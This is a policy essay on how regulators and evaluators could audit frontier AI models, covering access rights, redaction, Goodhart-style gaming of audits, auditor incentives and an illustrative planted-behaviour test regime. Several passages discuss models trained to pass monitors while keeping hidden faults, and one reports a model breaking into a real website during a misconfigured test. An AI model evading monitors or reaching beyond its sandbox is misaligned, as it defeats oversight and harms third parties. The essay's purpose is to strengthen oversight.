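The strongest legal power is in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider complies when the documents it has obtained do not settle the question. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which software sends queries to a model.) A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

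Article 92 does not mention weights or activations. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them, but a provider could dispute that. The power to evaluate models under the article also belongs to the Commission, so a university that suspects a fault can at most try to persuade the Commission to act. No evaluation under the article appears to have become public by early December 2026.

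American law has no clear equivalent. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, which goes further than the transparency duties in California and New York. The value of these audits for interpretability will depend on what the auditors must examine. If they check only whether a developer has followed its own published framework, they can work entirely from documents, and they will have nothing about interpretability to check if the framework leaves it out.

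Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill, in that form, appears to include a right for auditors to inspect a model's internals.

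In June 2026, Amodei proposed a stronger American rule in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified third parties, either a government agency or authorised private bodies, would test every model above a certain size for four risks, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. The essay's outline does not specify what the testers would be allowed to see.

### The embedded evaluators

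Companies have moved faster than legislators, though only by making promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The table shows the main arrangements the two companies had announced by the end of November.

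| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models | Anthropic | Risk assessments, by six staff with company hardware and office space | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
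| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
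| Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The details about Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Most of those about OpenAI come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the announcements at length.

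Of the six arrangements, only Goodfire's explicitly covers the model's internals, and its findings are mainly for the developer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but helping a developer debug its training runs is different from checking the developer's claims for the public. At Anthropic, METR's lack of access to model architecture would not stop it from training a probe, which needs only lists of activations, but would make it much harder to trace a computation through the network.

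Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out things an outsider would not think to look for. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone with a complaint.

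OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It's fair to judge a four-month pilot by what follows it, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

### The right to publish

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo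 may say so.

METR has a similar right at Anthropic. The company can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. During negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV, citing Reuters.

A separate project, which began before the embedded programme, shows the effect of redaction. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read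 a private version of the risk report, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders with access only to the public model could not have discovered this, because the evidence was in documents and in what staff knew.

Readers of an independent assessment cannot check evidence that the developer has redacted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

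This would be less of a problem if auditing methods were reliable, because readers could then trust the verdict as investors trust an auditor's signature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is nowhere near that stage, because it has no settled methods and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This argument applies especially to interpretability, where peer-reviewed studies have reached contradictory conclusions about the same network. The public would learn very little from an auditor's statement that "we examined the model's internals and found no concern" without the error rates of the auditor's methods.

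### The developers' case

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would be commercially damaging and would show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

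That is a serious argument about training methods, but it is much weaker for most figures in an interpretability disclosure. A rival learns almost nothing about how to build a better model from a probe's miss rate, the share of prompts that yielded a usable circuit, or a list of failed analyses. A few items could be sensitive, such as a comparison with the training computation of smaller models, and a regulator could receive those privately.

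Some evidence also supports the security argument. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and the key was only for public models, but small research organisations are clearly targets. Outside testers can also make dangerous mistakes. OpenAI described a test by the security firm Irregular in which a badly configured environment gave a model internet access, and the model broke into a real website whose address matched that of the fictional target.

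Such incidents are a good reason not to send weights to a dozen universities, but they don't count against access on the developer's own premises, where the developer still protects the weights. Developers are also vulnerable to such failures, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### The precedent of platform data

Under the voluntary programmes, the developer decides who gets access and what is confidential. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, gives both decisions to a regulator. Researchers who want internal data from a very large platform, for example to study how its recommendations spread disinformation, apply to a national authority. The authority checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. It then orders the platform to provide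 the data. A platform that objects on grounds of security or trade secrets has 15 days to ask for a change and must propose another way to meet the request.

The main drawback has been delay. The Act came into force in November 2022, but researchers could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Those rules let authorities require secure environments for sensitive data, much like the arrangements for AI models described above. Few published findings so far appear to use data obtained this way.

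A simpler part of Article 40, which entitles researchers to data already public on a platform, has applied for longer and has met resistance. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers. A legal right to access therefore needs a regulator willing to enforce it, and even then the first results may take years.

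An AI version could copy the vetting and the duty to propose an alternative, but it would need different rules for the data itself. A platform can export a table of posts with the names removed, but a researcher who wants to study a model's activations has to run the model, so the developer would also have to supply computing power and staff.

### Researchers without an invitation

Many useful audits start without the company's consent. American researchers who test a public model this way may breach its terms of service, and the company can close their accounts. They may also worry about claims under computer-crime or copyright law. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright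 exemption for such research, partly because it thought the obstacles came mainly from the companies' terms.

A legislature could fix this at little expense by barring developers from suing researchers or suspending their accounts if they follow published rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. That would protect researchers who study a model by querying it, but those who study a closed model's activations need the developer to give them access. They need legal protection as well, and it should cover disclosing a serious danger to a regulator even if the evidence is under a confidentiality agreement. Without that exception, an auditor who found a hidden fault in a model might be allowed to say that the developer had redacted something, but not to tell the authorities what it was.

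## How pressure for clean findings distorts them

An auditor with full access to a model can still write a misleading report if someone stands to gain from a clean one. Suppose a law lets a developer release a model as soon as it files an interpretability report with no serious findings, but delays the release by months if the report describes a fault. Every developer then has a reason to produce a clean report, whatever its model is like, so a clean report is weaker evidence of a sound model than it was before the law.

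The distortion of findings by pressure for clean ones is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in 1975, in British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it can happen, and a law that rewards clean reports is vulnerable to all four.

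### Four ways a measure can fail

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in AI, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious fault, and an honest analysis finds half of these and raises no false alarms. The law would let developers release the other 95 models immediately, including 5 faulty ones. Nobody has cheated, and a regulator who knows the miss rate can allow for it with Bayes' rule.

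Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Similarly, a deception probe might work on most models but miss deception in a much more capable one that represents it in a way the probe cannot detect. A law that favoured models with the lowest probe scores would then favour that model.

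Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it stood for, as a teacher would by raising everyone's marks. Developers that understand their models probably find it easier to write thorough reports about them, so a thorough report is a sign of understanding. If a law demands thorough reports, developers will hire people to write them, and the reports will improve without the developers understanding their models any better.

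In adversarial Goodhart, people with their own aims respond to the measure. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly invented story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them.

Pressure for easy evidence also comes from outside the law. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which companies are in a hurry to release products, governments want to compete with other countries, and behavioural tests are easier than studying a model's internals. All three favour quick, superficial evidence, and regulators who accept it under one law will probably accept it under the next. Seth and Sankarapu offer this as a reason to expect the problem to last and do not claim to have proved the cause.

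### Choosing the explanation that looks best

The simplest way for a firm to get a clean finding is to run several explanation methods and file the most flattering result. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it.

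Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement in several ways, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If two methods each list the five most important inputs for a decision by the hiring software, and three inputs are on both lists, the agreement is 60%. If only one list includes "employment history", the seller can file the list that leaves it out.

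The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed across different kinds of models and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The samples were small, but the finding matters for regulators. If data scientists usually have several explanations and no accepted rule for choosing between them, a firm can pick the best-looking one without departing from normal practice.

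A firm can also choose a model because of its explanation. *X Hacking* (2024) describes an automated search through defensible models that predict about equally well. The search looks for one whose explanation has a desired property, such as a sensitive input missing from the top few. This can be acceptable if the chosen model really relies less on that input. But the search may instead improve only the explanation, by finding a model that spreads the same influence over several related inputs, like the dozen measures of credit use in the earlier lending example.

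Fairwashing means manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews research on a common form, in which a firm explains a complex model with a simpler stand-in. Many stand-ins may copy the model about equally well but differ in how fair they look.

One check is to compare how well the stand-in copies the model for different groups. Suppose a stand-in for the hiring software matches 95% of its decisions overall, but 97.5% of those about men, who make up 80% of applicants, and only 85% of those about women. This may be because the stand-in leaves out the penalty for employment gaps. But any imperfect stand-in will be somewhat more accurate for some groups than for others, and the review concludes that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely. It also cites a study in which models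 discriminated on real data although their SHAP explanations looked unbiased. This was possible because SHAP tests a model partly on artificial inputs that differ from real ones.

### Reporting only the analyses that came out well

Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the common pitfalls in studies of a model's internals. They recommend testing a method on random or complete data and reporting the cases where it failed.

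Cherry-picking does not require a dishonest employee, because people tend to check a bad result harder than a good one. Suppose an analysis misses a certain fault 30% of the time. When it flags the model, the team suspects a bug, changes a setting and runs it again, stopping at the first clean result. If the team is willing to make four attempts and they are independent, the chance of getting a clean result for a faulty model is

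1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The team could truthfully report a miss rate of 30% for its method, but the procedure it followed has a miss rate of 76%, even if each change of setting was reasonable. The 76% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Real attempts on the same model would not be fully independent, so the miss rate would be lower, but still well above 30%.

### Tuning tools to a known test

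A firm that knows which faults a regulator plants can adjust its tools to find them, much as Volkswagen adjusted its cars to the laboratory test. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a milder version. Students' scores on two exams tend to be correlated, partly because some students are better at taking exams. If a teacher trains everyone in exam technique, scores may rise on both, but a student's score on one will probably predict the other less well.

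A firm's score on finding planted faults could rise while becoming a worse guide to how well the firm finds faults that nobody planted. A regulator can measure this by comparing the firm's results on kinds of fault the firm has seen before with those on new kinds.

### Choosing a lenient auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 a court there ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most plants chose and paid a certified private firm to do it.

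The rules required auditors to visit three times a year, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and they randomly selected about half of them for a new system:

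- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

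Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked some plants still under the old system. The table compares auditors' readings of particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, with the re-checks.

| System | Readings | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old | Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New | Just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

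Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the worst polluters and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the others had little reason to clean up. An accurate audit of an AI model would probably have just as little effect if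 the regulator did not act on a bad result.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without them. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, much more tentatively, at $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the re-checks started colluding with the auditors.

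Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the on-site re-checks had not started by 2019, and officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves. The officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Without re-checks, the regulator lacked its most direct way to discover a false reading.

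India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the new rules assign audits at random and bar auditors from projects where they have a financial, personal or professional interest. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

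A similar system for AI would charge developers a levy, pay evaluators from it, and let the regulator assign them. The company being evaluated would have no say in who examined it, unlike in the voluntary programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators would be scarce, since only a handful of organisations can currently examine a frontier model's internals, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of time.

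Re-checks would be harder to do for AI than for pollution. A second inspector can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody has an instrument that reliably detects a hidden aim in a model. A second team could rerun the evaluator's analysis, which would expose invented or careless results. But if the method itself missed a fault, the second team would miss it too, and planting faults is the only way to find out how often that happens. An AI evaluator might have the same reason as the Gujarat auditors not to measure properly, and also lack the reliable method those auditors had.

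### Training the model against the monitor

If a developer trains a model against the tools meant to monitor it, the model can come to pass their checks while still having the faults they were meant to detect. This is more harmful than a flattering report because the developer also loses its own means of finding those faults.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training optimizes heavily for an imperfect measure of quality. The paper said the models it tested were probably not capable enough to manipulate the measure actively, but that later models might be, and it warned against extrapolating its results to them. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2022.

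### Countermeasures and their costs

OpenAI's stated practice in 2026 is to avoid grading its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. A developer could likewise keep its probes out of training, but it would lose an easy way to suppress bad behaviour and would have to look for the cause instead.

A ban on training against a monitor is also not quite enough. A team can still select for a model that doesn't set off the probe by discarding every version that does, just as the team in the earlier example repeated its analysis until it got a clean result. A developer therefore needs at least one monitor that the training team cannot consult. That monitor will be more trustworthy in the final audit, but it cannot help the team catch problems early. Outsiders can't tell from the finished model whether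 the developer followed the rule, so they would need to see its training records.

If a developer registers its claim, method and thresholds before running an analysis, it can't quietly switch to a more flattering method afterwards. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after registration became standard. Trials changed in other ways over this period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

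Registration doesn't suit exploratory research well. A rule should let developers report unplanned findings, labelled as such, or it will discourage them from exploring. A developer could also run its analysis in secret and register it once it knew the result. The regulator can make this much less useful by choosing the test prompts after the developer has registered.

Unannounced re-checks can deter false reporting even if they cover only a fraction of the work. If a developer has falsified five analyses and a regulator repeats a random 20% of all the developer's analyses, the chance of catching at least one falsified analysis is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

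The penalty also has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a developer falsifies one analysis to release a model early, earns an extra $10 million, and keeps the money even if it is caught. With a 20% chance of a re-check, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would do little to deter this. Surprise tests also require a regulator with permanent access to the developer's systems and enough skilled staff to repeat the work, so they are probably the most expensive of these measures for the public.

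**Protecting firms that report bad findings.** In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was not deliberate or criminal and did not lead to an accident. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees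 on a lasting fix.

An AI regulator could offer developers similar terms, waiving the fine for a fault that a developer finds and reports itself. It should still require the developer to fix the fault, so the waiver would only partly solve the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified, that firms avoid looking for faults they would have to pay to repair.

The regulator would also have to avoid incentives that backfire. If it gave developers credit for each fault they reported, they could report trivial ones in bulk, or leave easy ones in place to discover later. Removing the penalty for reporting a fault is safer than rewarding the report.

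Confidentiality would work less well than it does in aviation. Once NASA removes the names from a pilot's report, any of thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a few companies train frontier models, so their rivals could often guess which one had reported a fault. A developer would therefore need legal protection more than anonymity. Even if a regulator promised not to fine the developer, injured customers could still sue and use its own report as evidence. Removing that risk would encourage developers to report more, but it would leave the people harmed by the fault worse off.

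## A complete requirement, clause by clause

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. A firm that publishes an unfavorable audit therefore gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The law does not require anyone to explain how the software works, but its record is probably the best evidence of what happens when a legislature orders firms to audit an algorithm and publish the result.

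The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often

If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb and Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

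### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover the software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said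 the law did not apply to them.

A longer search, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It looked for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of the 500 use applicant-tracking software, though not all of it would fall under the law.

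The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

That choice makes financial sense. City guidance says employers need not act on a bad audit, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out, but a published one could help a rejected applicant sue. Since December 2025, state law has expressly allowed claims based on discriminatory effects alone. Suppose an employer sees a 5% chance that publishing will bring a lawsuit costing $2 million, which is an expected cost of $100,000. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Hiding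 the audit is cheaper unless the employer sees at least an 18% chance of paying the full year's fine.

### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report a missing audit, summary or notice. But an applicant who sees no audit cannot know whether the law required one, and the department received very few complaints.

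The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

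Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies came from lists of firms that had already published audits, so the department's check could not have caught a firm that published nothing. They work for a consultancy that sells such audits and gain if employers expect strict enforcement, but here they are describing the Comptroller's method rather than making a prediction.

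Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller evidently disagreed, and the department blamed its reliance on complaints on limited resources. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

The department may become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. But it would still have to prove, employer by employer, how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

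### An illustrative requirement

The requirement below is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It applies to the largest general-purpose models and addresses only the danger that a model has a harmful behaviour which its developer did not intend and ordinary tests miss.

1. **Who and when.** A developer must register every model that it trains with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and state the total. Clauses 2 to 6 apply to a registered model if the total, including the training of any model it was built from, exceeds 10²⁶. The developer must complete clauses 2 to 4 before anyone relies on the model, inside or outside the company.
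2. **Claim.** The developer must state the share of hidden behaviours, of the kinds on the regulator's list, that its analysis of the model would find.
3. **Disclosure.** The developer must report its analysis on a standard page, including failed attempts, missing data and the hours it spent. The regulator keeps every version on a permanent public register.
4. **Test.** The regulator gives the developer at least 80 altered copies of the model, some with a planted behaviour and some sound, in proportions it keeps secret. The developer may use any method. It passes if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, meaning the range of true rates that the result leaves plausible, lies above 70%, and the interval for its false alarm rate lies below 20%.
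5. **Outside access.** An evaluator whom the regulator picks at random, and pays from a levy on developers, may inspect the model's weights, activations and experiment logs on the developer's premises, and may publish its findings.
6. **Consequences.** A developer that fails the test pays no fine, but must keep stricter safeguards, which the regulator has listed in advance, until it passes. It pays a fine if its claim is higher than the whole interval for its detection rate. The largest fines are for failing to register, falsifying a disclosure or refusing access.
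7. **Revision.** Every two years the regulator must publish the results and reissue the list of behaviours, the thresholds and the safeguards. The old ones stay in force until it does.

Clause 1 removes the employer's discretion that weakened Local Law 144. The regulator can check a computing total against electricity bills and cloud invoices, whereas the weight a recruiter gives to a score is a matter of opinion. Registration starts at a tenth of the main threshold so that a large developer that fails to register is already in breach. But computation is a crude measure of danger. A developer could stop just below the limit, or make a dangerous model with little computation, and only the revision every two years would correct this.

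The clause also applies to the company that trained the model. New York City regulates employers, who mostly rent their software and, like their auditors, usually lack access to the vendor's systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Clauses 3 to 5 specify both.

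Clause 3 covers missing data because it can change a result. Suppose hiring software advances 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women and 8 of 40 people whose sex the employer did not record. The published impact ratio for women is 0.84. If all 40 were women, it would be 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that such gaps could often push a tool's ratio below 0.8. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but they published their data and code. They also found employers erasing old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, which is why the requirement includes a permanent register.

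Under clause 6, a poor result does not ban a model. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that evidence about a model's internals should inform the decision to deploy it but not settle it, just as hospitals rely on surgeons without knowing what happens in their brains. They propose scoring each use of an AI system on six properties, such as monitoring, a named responsible party and a plan for withdrawal. They would prohibit any use that lacks one of these properties, however well it scores on the others.

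The illustrative requirement borrows the rule that strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, so a developer that passes the test must still allow access. But Konrad and colleagues give each property a score of 1 if it is "present and sufficiently documented". A firm could earn that score with paperwork, so clause 4 requires a measured result.

### Three invented developers

Developer A discloses that its tools are weak. It lists 14 failed analyses and claims it would find about 30% of hidden behaviours. Developer B's disclosure looks more impressive, with thousands of labelled features, a probe with an AUROC of 98% and no failed analyses. Developer B claims it would find 90%, and Developer C claims 85%. Each test uses 40 copies with a planted behaviour and 40 without.

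| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed detection rate | 30% | 90% | 85% |
| Planted behaviours found | 13 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| 95% interval for detection rate | 20–48% | 16–43% | 77–96% |
| Sound copies wrongly flagged | 3 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| 95% interval for false alarm rate | 3–20% | 7–29% | 1–17% |
| Passes the test | No | No | Yes |
| Claim consistent with the result | Yes | No | Yes |
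| Consequence | Stricter safeguards | Stricter safeguards and a fine | Neither |

A regulator that had only the claims and disclosures would rank B first and A last. The test in clause 4 shows no clear difference between their tools, since 13 and 11 are well within the range of luck, but it does show that A's claim was accurate and B's was not.

The test also shows how much evidence a clean report from each developer provides. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and, generously, that such behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. If A reports that its model is clean, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls only from 10% to 7.5%. For B it falls to 8.7%, and for C to 1.2%.

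B will probably claim 25% the following year. Its tools will be no better, and it will face the same safeguards as A, but its customers and the regulator will no longer rely on a false figure. Both developers then have a reason to improve their tools, because passing the test would lift the safeguards.

The threshold is hard on good developers. To pass with 40 faulty and 40 sound copies, a developer must find at least 34 of the planted behaviours and wrongly flag no more than three sound copies. A developer with a true detection rate of 85% would miss the detection target about 39% of the time by chance. It should be allowed to retest with new behaviours, but the number of retests should be limited, because a developer with a true rate of only 70% has about a 2% chance of reaching the detection target in one attempt and an 11% chance of reaching it at least once in five. One retest, with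 both results on the register, is a reasonable compromise.

### How a developer could still game it

Developers can still game clause 4. Developer C might have had 30 of its best people work on the test for a month, then had two people spend an afternoon examining the model it sells. Its 90% result would be genuine, but it would be weak evidence of the quality of the analysis in its disclosure.

The regulator could limit the hours a developer spends on each test copy to the hours it recorded for its real model, and the outside evaluator could check both figures in the logs. This would reduce the difference in effort but not eliminate it, since people concentrate harder when they know someone is marking their work. The regulator could also slip an altered copy into the developer's routine work without warning. One copy would provide almost no information about the detection rate, but the possibility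 might discourage a developer from treating routine analysis as a formality.

The regulator's list of behaviours is another weak point. Developers will lobby for kinds of behaviour that their tools already find, and they know more about those tools than the regulator does. Publishing each developer's results for each kind would at least make it obvious if the list had become too easy.

### Fines that do not punish candour

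New York's employers had a reason to stay silent because publishing a bad result cost more than publishing nothing. Clause 6 reverses that order. A bad result costs no fine, an inflated claim costs something, and silence or falsification costs the most. The fine for an inflated claim could be

fine = 3% × annual turnover × (claimed rate − upper limit of the interval)

If B has a turnover of $4 billion, the fine is 3% × $4 billion × (0.90 − 0.43), or about $56 million. A developer could avoid the fine by claiming 0%, but this would gain it nothing, because the safeguards depend on the measured result. The law would also have to bar developers from advertising a higher rate than they claimed.

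Being candid still burdens A with stricter safeguards. If these were too severe, a developer in A's position would be tempted to cheat on the test. The safeguards also don't protect A from lawsuits by its customers, and a legislature would have to decide separately whether those customers could use A's disclosure against it.

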